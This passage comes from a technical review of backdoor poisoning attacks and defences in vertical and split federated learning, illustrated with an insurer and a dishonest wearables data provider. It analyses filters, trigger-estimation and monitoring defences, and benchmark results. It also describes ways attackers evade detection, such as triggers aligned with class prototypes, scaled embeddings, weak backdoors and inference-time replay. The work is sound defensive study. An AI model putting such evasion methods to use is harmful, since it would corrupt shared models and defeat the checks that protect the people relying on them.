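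Some triggers don't make a sample look unusual. Suppose the insurer applies the method to the wearables firm's embeddings alone, with $(1, -0.5)$ as the prototype for approved customers and $(-1, 0.5)$ for rejected ones. Adding the trigger $(1, -1)$ to a typical approved customer's embedding gives $(2, -1.5)$, which points in almost the same direction as the prototype and has a score of 0.02. An honest approved customer with the embedding $(1, 0)$ has a score of 0.15. The poisoned sample looks more typical than the honest one because the trigger points in roughly the same direction as the approved class's prototype.

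#### Half of every class

The server turns the scores into ranks. In a class with the set of scores $S_c$, sample $k$ gets

$$p_k = \frac{|\{s \in S_c : s \ge s_k\}| + 1}{|S_c| + 1},$$

and the server keeps it only if $p_k > \alpha$. The default for $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in SecureSplit, is 0.5. With nine approved customers whose scores all differ, the result is always the same:

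| Position, highest score first | $p_k$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 | Discard |
| 2nd | 0.3 | Discard |
| 3rd | 0.4 | Discard |
| 4th | 0.5 | Discard |
| 5th | 0.6 | Keep |
| 6th to 9th | 0.7 to 1.0 | Keep |

The server discards four of the nine customers whether or not one of them carries a trigger, and it would do so even if the nine scores were almost identical. In larger classes, the discarded share approaches one half. With 500 samples per class, roughly what a CIFAR-10 batch contains in these tests, the server discards 249 from each class in every round.

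The half of the customers it loses are the least typical members of their class, such as a healthy person who hardly ever walks or an approved customer with a rare illness. The server recalculates the scores in each round, so a borderline customer may return, but a very unusual one will probably be left out repeatedly. An insurer needs its model most for unusual customers, since typical ones are easy to judge.

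*ProtoGuard-SL* does not report such a loss of accuracy. In its main tests, clean accuracy was between 0 and 8 percentage points higher with the filter than without it. However, the unfiltered model in this comparison was under attack. The paper gives no result for the filter on clean training data, so it does not show how much accuracy the insurer would lose by using the filter when there is no attack.

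#### Does the rank rule give a guarantee?

The formula resembles a conformal p-value, a statistical tool that comes with a proven limit on false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how it works. The user trains a scoring method on one set of clean data, calculates scores for a second clean set, and then ranks each new sample against that second set. If the new sample comes from the same distribution as the clean data, then for any threshold $t$

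$$\Pr(p \le t) \le t .$$

This limits how often the test flags an honest sample, but not how often it misses a poisoned one. At a threshold of 0.5, the only guarantee is that an honest sample has at most a 50 per cent chance of being flagged.

ProtoGuard-SL also lacks the clean reference data. It builds the prototypes, scores and ranks from the same embeddings it is checking. With a separate clean set, the insurer could choose a threshold of 1 per cent and treat a much larger share of flagged samples as evidence of an attack. When a class is ranked against itself, the share is fixed in advance, so it cannot indicate an attack. The formula also counts each sample twice, once in the set of scores and once in the added 1, so the most suspicious of nine samples gets 0.2 rather than 0.1.

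Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied reference sets that contain some outliers. They proved that the limit on false alarms usually still holds, but the test misses more outliers. For example, an outlier that scores higher than all nine clean reference samples gets a p-value of 0.1. If two of the nine were instead outliers with even higher scores, it would get 0.3. They assumed that nobody designed the outliers to escape detection, so their result doesn't cover a client that chooses its own trigger.

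Bashari and colleagues also warn against simply deleting the highest-scoring samples, because this removes honest ones and distorts the estimate of what is normal. They suggest having a person check a few of the most suspicious samples, for example 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers. The insurer cannot inspect the raw records, but it could send its most suspicious cases to an auditor who reruns the client's bottom model.

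#### Results and ablation

With ProtoGuard-SL in place, between 3 and 8 per cent of attacks succeeded across three attacks and three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and Bank Marketing). Without a defence, the figure was 89 to 95 per cent. The designers then removed one part of the method at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Version | VILLAIN | He and colleagues' attack | BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6% | 5% | 3% |
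| Without separate treatment of each class | 23% | 27% | 19% |
| Without similarities to the other classes | 36% | 34% | 21% |
| Without the similarity vectors | 41% | 48% | 35% |

The threshold matters even more. VILLAIN succeeded 68 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 6 per cent at 0.5. At 0.9, the attack stayed weak but clean accuracy fell from 83 to 57 per cent.

The jump between 0.3 and 0.5 may come from the amount of poison. If the poisoning rate of 5 per cent refers to all samples, about half of the target class on CIFAR-10 carried the trigger. Discarding 30 per cent of the class could then remove at most 60 per cent of the poisoned samples, while discarding half could remove nearly all of them. But with half of the class poisoned, the median no longer reliably represents clean samples. If the rate instead refers to the target class alone, the filter missed many of the poisoned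 samples even though it discarded six times as many samples as the attacker had altered, so its scores separate poisoned and clean samples poorly. Neither reading fits well with the claim that a poisoned sample clearly stands out.

Another reason for doubt is that *SecureSplit* and *ProtoGuard-SL*, which have an author in common, report accuracies of about 80 per cent or more on CIFAR-10 without a defence, using bottom models made only of fully connected layers. Fully connected networks normally do much worse on photographs than convolutional ones, yet Cho and colleagues reached only about 77 per cent with a large convolutional network and the same number of clients. The published descriptions probably leave out something important about the set-up. *ProtoGuard-SL* cites *SecureSplit* but does not test against it, so there is no direct comparison of the two filters.

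### FILTER

In *FILTER*, Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) assume a better-informed attacker, who knows the labels of enough samples to plant a backdoor and can start poisoning at any time. They call their method the first effective defence against a client with such knowledge, although Cho and colleagues had already tested VFLIP against attackers who knew the labels. FILTER takes no action for the first 85 of 100 passes through the training data, so that the backdoor can form, and then uses the backdoor to find the poisoned samples.

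#### Vectors that are too similar

The embedding-based filter looks for embeddings that are unusually similar. A client that uses He and colleagues' attack sends one trigger vector for several target-class customers, perhaps with a little noise. Genuine embeddings differ more from one another. The server therefore compares the embeddings that each client sends for customers with the same label, and groups those less than $\tau = 0.001$ apart. It gives the customers in each client's largest group random labels, so that the top model cannot link the repeated vector to the target class.

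On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues' attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against the full defence and 85 per cent of the time without this filter. The filter made little difference to the other attacks, which do not replace whole vectors. A client could also get round the fixed distance by scaling up its embeddings, which is also a problem for trigger searches.

#### Samples that only the suspect model finds easy

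The loss-based filter is for triggers that the client adds to an otherwise genuine embedding, as in VILLAIN. Instead of tracking how fast each sample's loss falls, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does, FILTER compares the losses of two top models:

1. **Warm-up.** The server creates a second top model with random weights. It trains this model on the 15 per cent of each batch for which the original model has the highest loss. Late in training, a backdoored model has a very low loss on poisoned samples, so few of them should be in this group.
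2. **Partitioning.** The server gives each sample $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{L_{\text{orig}}(i)}{\left| L_{\text{orig}}(i) - L_{\text{new}}(i) \right|},$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the losses of the two models. It trains the new model on the samples with the highest scores. The share $q$ starts at 15 per cent and grows after each pass to $q + 0.15(1 - q)$, up to a limit of 90 per cent.

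3. **Unlearning.** In the last few passes, the server shuffles the labels of the 10 per cent of samples with the lowest scores and trains the new model on them too. This breaks any link to the trigger that the new model has picked up.

The server then uses the new model for predictions and no longer needs the original. The insurer's simple model shows how the scores work. Suppose that the new model has not learned the trigger and is slightly less confident about everyone:

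| Customer labelled "approve" | Loss, original model | Loss, new model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0.079 | 0.127 | 1.6 |
| Very good customer | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary customer with the trigger | 0.004 | 0.079 | 0.05 |

The poisoned customer has the lowest score, but the very good customer's score is close to it. Some honest samples will therefore end up with shuffled labels. Hu and colleagues argue that this does little harm to clean accuracy.

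#### Results

Hu and colleagues tested FILTER with two clients and 3 per cent poisoning. "Mask" is a simple attack that overwrites part of the embedding with a fixed pattern. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, without and with FILTER.

| Attack | Bank Marketing | German Credit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 99.5 → 0.0 | 69.0 → 9.0 | 100.0 → 10.4 | 91.0 → 10.5 | 93.6 → 3.9 |
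| He and colleagues | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 | 94.0 → 0.2 | 93.7 → 0.1 |
| BadVFL | 77.8 → 0.0 | 42.0 → 11.0 | 45.9 → 27.3 | 73.1 → 23.3 | 93.6 → 32.3 |
| Mask | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 2.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 88.7 → 17.4 | 92.9 → 9.4 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than about three percentage points. With four or eight clients, the success rate on the two photograph datasets stayed below 24 per cent. The unlearning step contributed a great deal, since VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 55 per cent without it.

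FILTER's perfect results on Bank Marketing are less impressive than they look. The task is to predict whether customers will accept a bank's offer, and about 88 per cent decline. A model that always predicts "no" would be right that often, and no trigger could make it predict "yes". FILTER's models had a clean accuracy of 88.1 or 88.2 per cent, so they may have done little more than predict "no" every time. Three older defences in the comparison also had 88.1 per cent accuracy and an attack success rate of exactly zero.

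BadVFL was the hardest attack to stop. Hu and colleagues explain that the warm-up depends on the original model having a very low loss on poisoned samples. If the model has only partly learned the backdoor, those samples look more like clean ones, so a weaker backdoor can get past the filter more easily than a strong one.

Hu and colleagues also found that the attack became less successful when the client started at the 90th pass or stopped before the unlearning step. They did not test an attacker who chooses which customers to poison in order to evade the filter. A client can recognise the target-class customers that the model classifies poorly, because their gradients are larger. If it started adding the trigger to them as the warm-up began, many would have a high loss and enter the training data for the supposedly clean model.

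### What the three filters assume

All three filters need most of the relevant data to be benign, but they differ in what they compare and what they flag as suspicious.

| | SecureSplit | ProtoGuard-SL | FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compares | All customers in a batch | Customers in the same class | One client's vectors within a class, and the losses of two top models |
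| Suspicious sign | Far from the overall median | Unusual for its class | Nearly identical vectors, or easy only for the original model |

For a clean-label attack, the share of poison in the target class matters more than the share in the whole dataset. Suppose the insurer offers a discount to 2 per cent of its customers, and the wearables firm poisons 1.5 per cent of all embeddings, all within this group. Three quarters of the class then carry the trigger. ProtoGuard-SL's prototype would represent the poisoned customers, and the filter would discard the clean ones as unusual. Targeting ordinary approvals is harder because approved customers are the larger class, so the same amount of poison makes up a much smaller share of it.

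The other common assumption is that poison disturbs the normal structure of the data. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this when they scored each embedding by comparing its largest number with what was normal for that client. The score separated poisoned from honest embeddings almost perfectly when an attack worked well, but poorly when it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. This seems to contradict the plots in *ProtoGuard-SL*, where poisoned and honest embeddings overlap. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues examined each client separately, whereas *ProtoGuard-SL* plots the clients' combined embeddings, in which one client's trigger is diluted. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark does not include any of the three filters, so the only results for these defences come from their designers.

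A filter that works only during training cannot stop an attack that begins at inference. Liu and colleagues' triggerless attacker sends unaltered embeddings throughout training, so the filter has no altered ones to remove. ProtoGuard-SL might slightly help this attacker, because it trains the top model mainly on typical members of each class, and the forged vector imitates one.

The insurer could keep a filter running after training, but the attack would still be hard to catch. ProtoGuard-SL and FILTER need the true label, which the insurer does not have for a new applicant. If the insurer used the predicted label, the forged vector would match the "approve" prototype, since the attacker built the vector from approved customers' embeddings. SecureSplit needs no labels, but it looks for vectors far from the centre of the data, and an average of approved customers' embeddings is unlikely to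 be that far out.

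## Checking the server's predictions and weights: UBD, VFLMonitor, GBD and SafeSplit

The insurer can also look for a backdoor in its own top model, since it sees the model's predictions for every customer and how the weights change during training. UBD uses the predictions to estimate the trigger and then repairs the top model. VFLMonitor and GBD check individual requests once the model is in use. SafeSplit compares successive versions of the server's weights, but it is designed for a form of split learning in which clients hold data on different people.

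### UBD: estimating the trigger from stored embeddings

Neural Cleanse searches for any small change that leads to the target class, which causes trouble with embeddings because "small" has no fixed meaning there. UBD, short for Universal Backdoor Defense, tests only one change per class and takes it from the training data. Chen, Xiang and colleagues, in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), assume that the server has stored the training embeddings and also has a small clean validation set. After training, the server does the following for each class $k$:

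1. It selects the training samples with label $k$ that the model also assigns to $k$. This is the label consistency check.
2. It splits their embeddings, joined across clients, into two clusters with k-means and treats the smaller cluster, $C_k$, as poisoned.
3. It estimates a trigger by subtracting the average clean validation embedding of the class, $\bar{e}_k$, from the average of the small cluster:

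$$\hat{\delta}_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{e \in C_k} e \;-\; \bar{e}_k .$$

4. It adds $\hat{\delta}_k$ to the validation embeddings of all other classes and measures how many of them the model now assigns to $k$.

The server takes the class with the highest share in the last step to be the attacker's target.

Suppose the wearables firm's typical embedding of an approved customer is $(1, -0.5)$, or $(2, -1.5)$ with the trigger. If clustering separates the two groups, the difference between their typical embeddings is $(1, -1)$, which is the trigger. Adding it to the rejected applicant's embedding raises the score from $-2.5$ to $0.5$, so the insurer finds the backdoor.

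This improves on activation clustering, where a poisoned cluster looked clean because VILLAIN's poisoned samples had correct labels. UBD tests whether the difference between the cluster's samples and ordinary samples of the class can change the predictions for other samples, rather than whether the cluster's labels are correct.

A real difference between customers can have the same effect. If the smaller cluster contains very active customers with a typical embedding of $(2.2, -1.1)$, the estimated trigger is $(1.2, -0.6)$, which also adds 3 points to the score. UBD would then identify "approve" as the target class, although nobody has tampered with anything. The procedure cannot report that a model is clean, because some class always has the highest share.

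The method can also fail if the attacker poisons most of the target class. The smaller cluster then contains the clean samples, and their average is close to the clean validation average, so the estimated trigger almost disappears.

#### Repairing the top model

Once it has a target class $t$ and an estimated trigger $\hat{\delta}$, the server retrains only the top model, using the validation set. Let $g_k(e)$ be the probability that the top model gives class $k$ when it receives the joined embeddings $e$. For a sample with label $y$, the server minimises

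$$-\log g_y(e) - 0.1 \log\big(1 - g_t(e + \hat{\delta})\big) - \log g_y(e + \hat{\delta}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{q \neq y} g_q(e + \hat{\delta})\Big) + R .$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean embeddings. The term with the factor 0.1 penalises the model for predicting the target class when the trigger is present, and the next two reward it for still giving the correct label. $R$ keeps the averages and variances inside the top model close to those recorded during training.

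In the insurer's simple model, a complete repair would discard much of the honest information in the firm's embeddings. The closest weights to $(2, -1)$ that make the trigger $(1, -1)$ ineffective are $(0.5, 0.5)$. With these weights, the scores for the firm's embeddings of a typical approved customer and the rejected applicant would differ by half a point, compared with 5 points before. An embedding with hundreds of numbers has many other directions for honest information, so the top model can ignore one direction and lose less of that information.

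#### Results with two clients

Chen and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the training data for validation and repeated each experiment five times. They also tested BTI-DBF, a 2024 method that searches for triggers. They had to apply it to the embeddings because the server cannot access the raw data. The table shows VILLAIN's success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | No defence | BTI-DBF | UBD |
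|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% (82.5%) | 17.9% (75.8%) | 1.4% (82.5%) |
| NUS-WIDE | 100.0% (85.8%) | 22.1% (82.0%) | 2.2% (85.6%) |
| CINIC-10 | 99.9% (75.2%) | 41.2% (70.4%) | 5.7% (71.7%) |
| ImageNette | 100.0% (73.2%) | 41.2% (70.4%) | 0.0% (72.2%) |

The BTI-DBF results suggest that a trigger search can sometimes work on embeddings, but they varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 36 percentage points. The ImageNette figures are probably a copying error, since they match the CINIC-10 figures to the last decimal, including the standard deviations.

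UBD also worked against LRB, an attack in which the client swaps embeddings between customers. When the server requests a target-class customer's embedding, the client sends a poisoned one instead, and the server pairs it with the target label. This has much the same effect as changing a label. UBD cut LRB's success rate from 88–96 per cent to 0–11 per cent.

The label consistency check contributed less to these results than the paper's title suggests. In a clean-label attack, nearly all honest samples of the target class have matching labels and predictions, so they pass the check along with the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE, clustering separated VILLAIN's samples perfectly with or without the check. On CINIC-10, the server using the check found only 53 per cent of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of the clean ones.

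Surprisingly, the repair still worked on CINIC-10, possibly because a mixed cluster gives a weaker but still useful estimate of the trigger. If half of the cluster is poisoned and the rest is typical of the class, the estimated trigger points in the same direction as the true one but is half as large.

The top model's design probably helped too. It had a single layer, so adding a given trigger changed the class scores by the same amount for every customer, an effect that an average trigger describes well. In a deeper model, a trigger's effect can depend on the rest of the embedding. Zhao and colleagues used two-layer top models and found that UBD hardly changed the average attack success rate on four of five naturally divided datasets.

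#### One target and a clean validation set

UBD repairs the link between a trigger and only one target class. If the insurer sorts applicants into several price bands, the wearables firm could implant one trigger for the cheapest band and another for the next cheapest, and UBD would leave one in place. Two dishonest clients with different targets would cause the same problem. The insurer could run UBD again after each repair, but it would need a rule for when to stop.

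The clean validation set would be hard for the insurer to obtain, although Chen and colleagues consider it a reasonable requirement because every developer needs data to check a model's accuracy. The insurer's embeddings come from the same clients it is trying to check. As with Fine-Pruning, a few altered embeddings would barely affect the averages but could do more harm during retraining.

### VFLMonitor: comparing the classes that each client suggests

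VFLMonitor (Xu and colleagues, 2025) defends against "one-party hijacking", Qiu and colleagues' term for attacks in which a single dishonest client takes control of the prediction. Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle about reaching a correct decision when some participants may send false messages.

VFLIP predicts one client's embedding from another's, then compares the embeddings number by number. VFLMonitor instead compares the classes predicted from them. The server obtains a separate prediction for each client and takes the $k$ most likely classes, known as the top-$k$ classes. If the wearables firm's top-$k$ classes are very different from the clinic's, one of the two embeddings may be false.

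A simplified version of the rule shows why $k$ matters. Suppose there are ten classes and the server raises an alarm when two clients' lists have no class in common. If a forged embedding produces a list unrelated to the honest client's, the chance of an alarm is

$$\binom{10-k}{k} \Big/ \binom{10}{k} .$$

Suppose that, for an honest pair, each list includes the true class 60 per cent of the time at $k = 1$, 80 per cent at $k = 2$, 90 per cent at $k = 3$ and 95 per cent at $k = 4$, independently of the other list. There is no alarm when both lists include the true class, so the false alarm rate is at most the probability that at least one list omits it.

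| $k$ | Forged embeddings that cause an alarm | Honest pairs that cause an alarm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 64% |
| 2 | 62% | 36% |
| 3 | 29% | 19% |
| 4 | 7% | 10% |

A short list catches most forgeries but also flags many honest customers whose records are ambiguous. A long list misses more forgeries because almost any two clients agree on something. The best length, $k$, depends on how well each client can predict the class alone, which differs between datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that VFLMonitor needs a different $k$ for each dataset, and that the choice strongly affects both detection and false alarms. A server cannot easily tune $k$, because measuring the detection rate requires examples of the attack.

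An insurer that only approves or rejects applicants has to use $k = 1$, because with $k = 2$ every list would contain both classes. It must then treat every disagreement between the firm and the clinic as suspicious, including honest ones about healthy people who rarely walk.

VFLMonitor can be used without knowing how many clients are dishonest. But according to Zhao and colleagues, it requires clean reference embeddings, and in their benchmark it never combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

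### GBD: looking at how the model responds

A trigger may also be detectable from how the top model reaches its answer. In *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) base their defence, GBD, on the unusually strong link between samples with a trigger and the target class, and on the difference between the model's responses to these samples and to clean ones.

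GBD turns these differences into two statistics, class activation probability and class activation contribution, and uses them to calculate how likely each incoming request is to contain a trigger. It runs after training, so it can check a new applicant whose true label nobody knows yet.

The idea behind a contribution statistic is easiest to see in a top model with two hidden neurons. The first responds to the ordinary features of approved customers, and the second has learned to respond to the trigger. Each neuron adds its output, multiplied by a weight, to the score for "approve":

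| Request | Added by neuron 1 | Added by neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest approved customer | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Rejected applicant with trigger | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Rejected applicant with an approved customer's embedding | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The totals are similar, but the fraudulent request in the second row gets nearly all of its score from a neuron that contributes little for honest customers. The insurer could flag that request without knowing what the trigger looks like. The forged embedding in the third row uses the same neuron as an honest one, so this comparison cannot detect it.

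The separation may be less clear in a real model, where some neurons probably respond to both VILLAIN's trigger and honest embeddings. This overlap is less of a problem for detection than for pruning, because the server can look for an unusual combination of outputs without removing those neurons.

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier defences either overlook the latest attacks or have limited success. GBD seems to be called "general" because it judges the model's response, whatever form the trigger takes. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on both tables and images. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless count GBD among the defences that depend on clean reference embeddings. In their benchmark, it lowered the average attack success rate on all five naturally divided datasets by 5 to 36 percentage points and reduced clean accuracy by at most about 4 points.

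### SafeSplit: rolling back to an earlier version

In *SafeSplit*, Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) consider clients that each hold complete records of different people, along with the labels. These could be smartphones training a large model together but lacking the computing power to run all of it. Each phone runs the first few layers (the head) and the last few (the tail), while a server runs the large middle section (the backbone). Unlike the insurer, this server sees neither the labels nor the final predictions.

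The clients take turns training on their own data, and each then passes its head and tail to the next client, which continues from there. A dishonest client can therefore poison the model for every client that follows. It also has more freedom than the wearables firm, because it can change labels and choose its own loss.

#### How the server chooses a version

With $N$ clients, the server keeps the last $N$ versions of the backbone, one from each client's turn. Let $B_t$ be the weights after turn $t$. Before the next client starts, the server calculates two scores for each version.

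The first is based on the change the client made, $B_t - B_{t-1}$. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, and keeps only the low frequencies, $S_t$. Earlier research found that these change most when a network learns something new. The score adds up the distances to the closest other versions, just enough of them to form a majority:

$$E_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{closest } N/2 + 1} \lVert S_t - S_i \rVert .$$

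Using only the closest versions stops an attacker from submitting extreme models to make honest clients look unusual.

The other score measures rotation. The angle between two versions is

$$\theta_{i,j} = \arccos \frac{B_i \cdot B_j}{\lVert B_i \rVert \, \lVert B_j \rVert} ,$$

and the server calculates how quickly these angles change from turn to turn. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the angle unchanged, so a client cannot hide a change of direction by altering the size of the weights.

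A version passes if it is among the $N/2 + 1$ lowest on both scores. If the newest version fails, the server goes back through the earlier ones until it finds one that passes. Suppose client 7 is dishonest and its version fails, while client 6's passes. Client 8 then starts from client 6's backbone and uses client 6's head and tail. Client 7 can take part again in the next round, so the server does not permanently exclude an honest client it misjudged.

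The rule rejects some versions even when everyone is honest. With ten clients, six of the ten stored versions pass on each score, so at least four always fail. Even so, SafeSplit lowered accuracy only slightly. With no attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds was 66.6 per cent with SafeSplit and 69.3 per cent without it.

#### Results with ten clients

In the main tests, two of the ten clients were dishonest. The "semantic" trigger is an ordinary feature of some pictures, in this case a striped background, and the attacker wants the model to classify cars in front of it as birds.

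| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3% → 0.0% | 66.6% → 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, coloured rectangle | 100.0% → 0.3% | 66.6% → 66.4% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2% → 0.0% | 98.7% → 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8% → 3.4% | 83.0% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), rectangle | 93.3% → 0.1% | 76.8% → 76.5% |
| Traffic signs, rectangle | 30.0% → 0.6% | 58.0% → 63.7% |

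The semantic backdoor also failed when 40 per cent of the clients were dishonest, which is close to the limit for a method that assumes an honest majority. Rieger and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the backbone and had it train with a penalty for looking unusual on one or both scores, but the success rate stayed at zero. They explain that a backdoor has to contradict what the model has learned from honest clients, which requires a noticeable change in the weights.

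Sheybani and colleagues later moved the inspection from the server to the clients in ZORRO, which makes no assumption about how many clients are dishonest.

#### Why this does not work for the insurer

SafeSplit can skip a client's contribution because clients take turns changing the backbone, and each turn produces a new version. In the insurer's system, the wearables firm and the clinic both contribute to every training step, so every update to the top model reflects both. Once the firm starts poisoning, no later version of the top model reflects only the honest clients' work.

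If the insurer looked separately at the first-layer weights that receive each client's embedding, it couldn't usefully compare the firm's weights with the clinic's, because the numbers in their embeddings have different meanings. It could compare the firm's weights with their own earlier values, but if the firm poisons the data steadily, all those values reflect the poisoning too.

Clean-label poisoning also weakens the reasoning behind SafeSplit. A dishonest phone trains the model to classify a car as a bird, so its update conflicts with those from honest phones. The wearables firm adds its trigger for customers who should be approved. Its update pushes the model towards the correct answer, as an honest one does, so it may not stand out.

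A rollback would be difficult in any case. If the insurer restored last week's top model, the clients would have to restore their bottom models from the same time, or their embeddings would no longer match it. Training would then continue with the same firm, because the model needs that firm's embeddings for every customer.

### HealSplit

*HealSplit* (2026) deals with split federated learning, in which clients again hold data on different people but train in parallel and regularly average their parts of the network. The server links similar embeddings in a graph and replaces samples that fit poorly with generated ones. Averaging makes the embeddings easier to compare, because all clients start each round with the same network and their embeddings have the same meaning. The insurer could build a separate graph for each client, which would be similar to the filters that compare customers,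 but a graph that mixed the firm's embeddings with the clinic's would make little sense.

### Attacks that begin after training

Of these defences, VFLMonitor is the best suited to an inference-only attack, because it compares what different clients suggest about the same applicant. It is meant to stop one-party hijacking, which includes Qiu and colleagues' replay attack. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark does not establish how well VFLMonitor would work against an inference-only attack, because the attacks tested there first poison the training data.

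The rest is inference from how the methods work, because Liu and colleagues did not test UBD, GBD or SafeSplit against their triggerless attack. GBD runs at the right time, but it checks for an abnormal response, and a vector typical of approved customers may produce a normal response. GBD would be more likely to detect the attack if the attacker amplified the vector heavily, or if the statistics reflected the conflict with the clinic's embedding.

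UBD and SafeSplit finish running before such an attack starts. UBD would still choose a class and retrain the top model, but if the retrained model blocked a replayed embedding, it would also reject any honest applicant for whom the clients sent the same embeddings.

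## Attacks and defences compared in one setting: the BVBench benchmark

Most of the figures so far come from teams that tested their own attack or defence on data and settings they chose. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran nine attacks and eight defences in one setting, the BVBench benchmark. Most attacks succeeded less often than their designers had reported. No defence kept the model accurate, stopped the attacks and restored the correct answers on every dataset.

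### The shared setting

Earlier studies used different networks, training algorithms and learning rates, and more than half of them had no official code. Zhao and colleagues therefore adapted or rewrote every method to run in one program. Each model trains for 50 passes through the data with the same algorithm and learning rate, and each top model has two layers. They mostly kept the designers' values for settings specific to one method, such as trigger strength. When those values differed between datasets, they used the CIFAR-10 values for every dataset.

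BVBench includes CIFAR-10 for comparison with earlier work. In its other five datasets, each client holds a different source or type of data instead of a strip of one photograph.

| Dataset | Content | Clients | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings of human activities | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and tabular data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
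| Vehicle | Sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Numerical features of web images | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

KUHAR and PTB-XL come from *MARS-VFL* and the other three from *VertiBench* (2023), both general benchmarks for vertical federated learning.

### How well the attacks worked

The nine attacks include VILLAIN, LMP, PMP and both attacks called BadVFL. The other four are BackSplitVFL, by He and colleagues, which replaces the whole embedding; HijackVFL, by Qiu and colleagues; LFBA, by Shen and colleagues; and BAEVFL, a 2025 attack on systems that encrypt their embeddings. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

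| Attack | Trigger in | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | Embedding | 88 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 88 | 82 |
| LMP | Embedding | 92 | 69 | 36 | 58 | 96 | 100 |
| PMP | Embedding | 50 | 30 | 42 | 33 | 91 | 94 |
| HijackVFL | Embedding | 64 | 39 | 8 | 29 | 90 | 96 |
| VILLAIN | Embedding | 10 | 15 | 0 | 26 | 41 | 55 |
| BadVFL (Xuan) | Raw data | 57 | 26 | 7 | 74 | 93 | 99 |
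| LFBA | Raw data | 26 | 21 | 8 | 78 | 95 | 98 |
| BAEVFL | Raw data | 68 | 28 | 6 | 28 | 33 | 70 |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | Raw data | 15 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 37 | 50 |
| *Trigger with no effect* | | *10* | *25* | *6* | *20* | *33* | *50* |

The last row is needed because Zhao and colleagues include samples that already belong to the target class in the success rate. If a sample's prediction does not depend on the attacker's target, it matches exactly one of the $C$ possible targets, so the success rate averaged over all targets is $1/C$. VILLAIN's 55 per cent on NUS-WIDE is therefore close to the score of an attack with no effect. A few scores are well below $1/C$, which would mean either that the attack pushed samples away from the target or that those runs did not cover every class.

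Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong. BackSplitVFL comes close, succeeding at least 72 per cent of the time on all six datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy on Satellite from 67 to 57 per cent and needs several known examples of the target class.

The result for VILLAIN is harder to interpret. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.99 per cent, while five later papers that reimplemented it reported between 76 and 100 per cent. In BVBench, VILLAIN also cut clean accuracy on KUHAR from 63 to 12 per cent, which suggests that something went wrong in training. One possible cause is the learning rate. As Cho and colleagues describe the attack, the client raises its own learning rate before it starts poisoning, so that the top model relies more on its embeddings. Bai and colleagues tuned this increase for the training algorithm SGD. BVBench uses Adam, which adjusts the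 size of each step itself, so the same increase could have a very different effect.

VILLAIN's low score is therefore better evidence that the attack depends on the training setup than that it is harmless. The insurer chooses that setup but cannot know in advance which choices will make an attack fail.

#### Target class, chance and labels

Zhao and colleagues repeated the attacks on Satellite with each class as the target. Nearly all of them worked best when the target was the largest class. This may be partly due to how they measured success, because a model tends to predict the largest class more often even without a trigger. The pattern became stronger when one client tried to plant a separate backdoor for every class. BackSplitVFL then succeeded 100 per cent of the time for the largest class and never for the others. In insurance this favours the attacker, who wants to sell approvals,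 because most applicants are approved.

Chance also affects the results. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero within two passes through the data and returned to 100 per cent two passes later. Its 33 per cent in the table may therefore be an average of runs that happened to end when the rate was high and runs that happened to end when it was low.

Knowing the labels did not guarantee that an attack would succeed. Zhao and colleagues tested LFBA while varying how many of the client's labels were correct. On Vehicle, reducing label quality by 20 per cent could cut the success rate by more than 25 per cent, but on Satellite the attack failed even when all the labels were correct.

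On NUS-WIDE, two dishonest clients with the same target succeeded much more often than one, while two with different targets interfered with each other. If the wearables firm sold approvals and the clinic wanted certain people rejected, each could spoil the other's backdoor.

#### Embedding triggers and raw-data triggers

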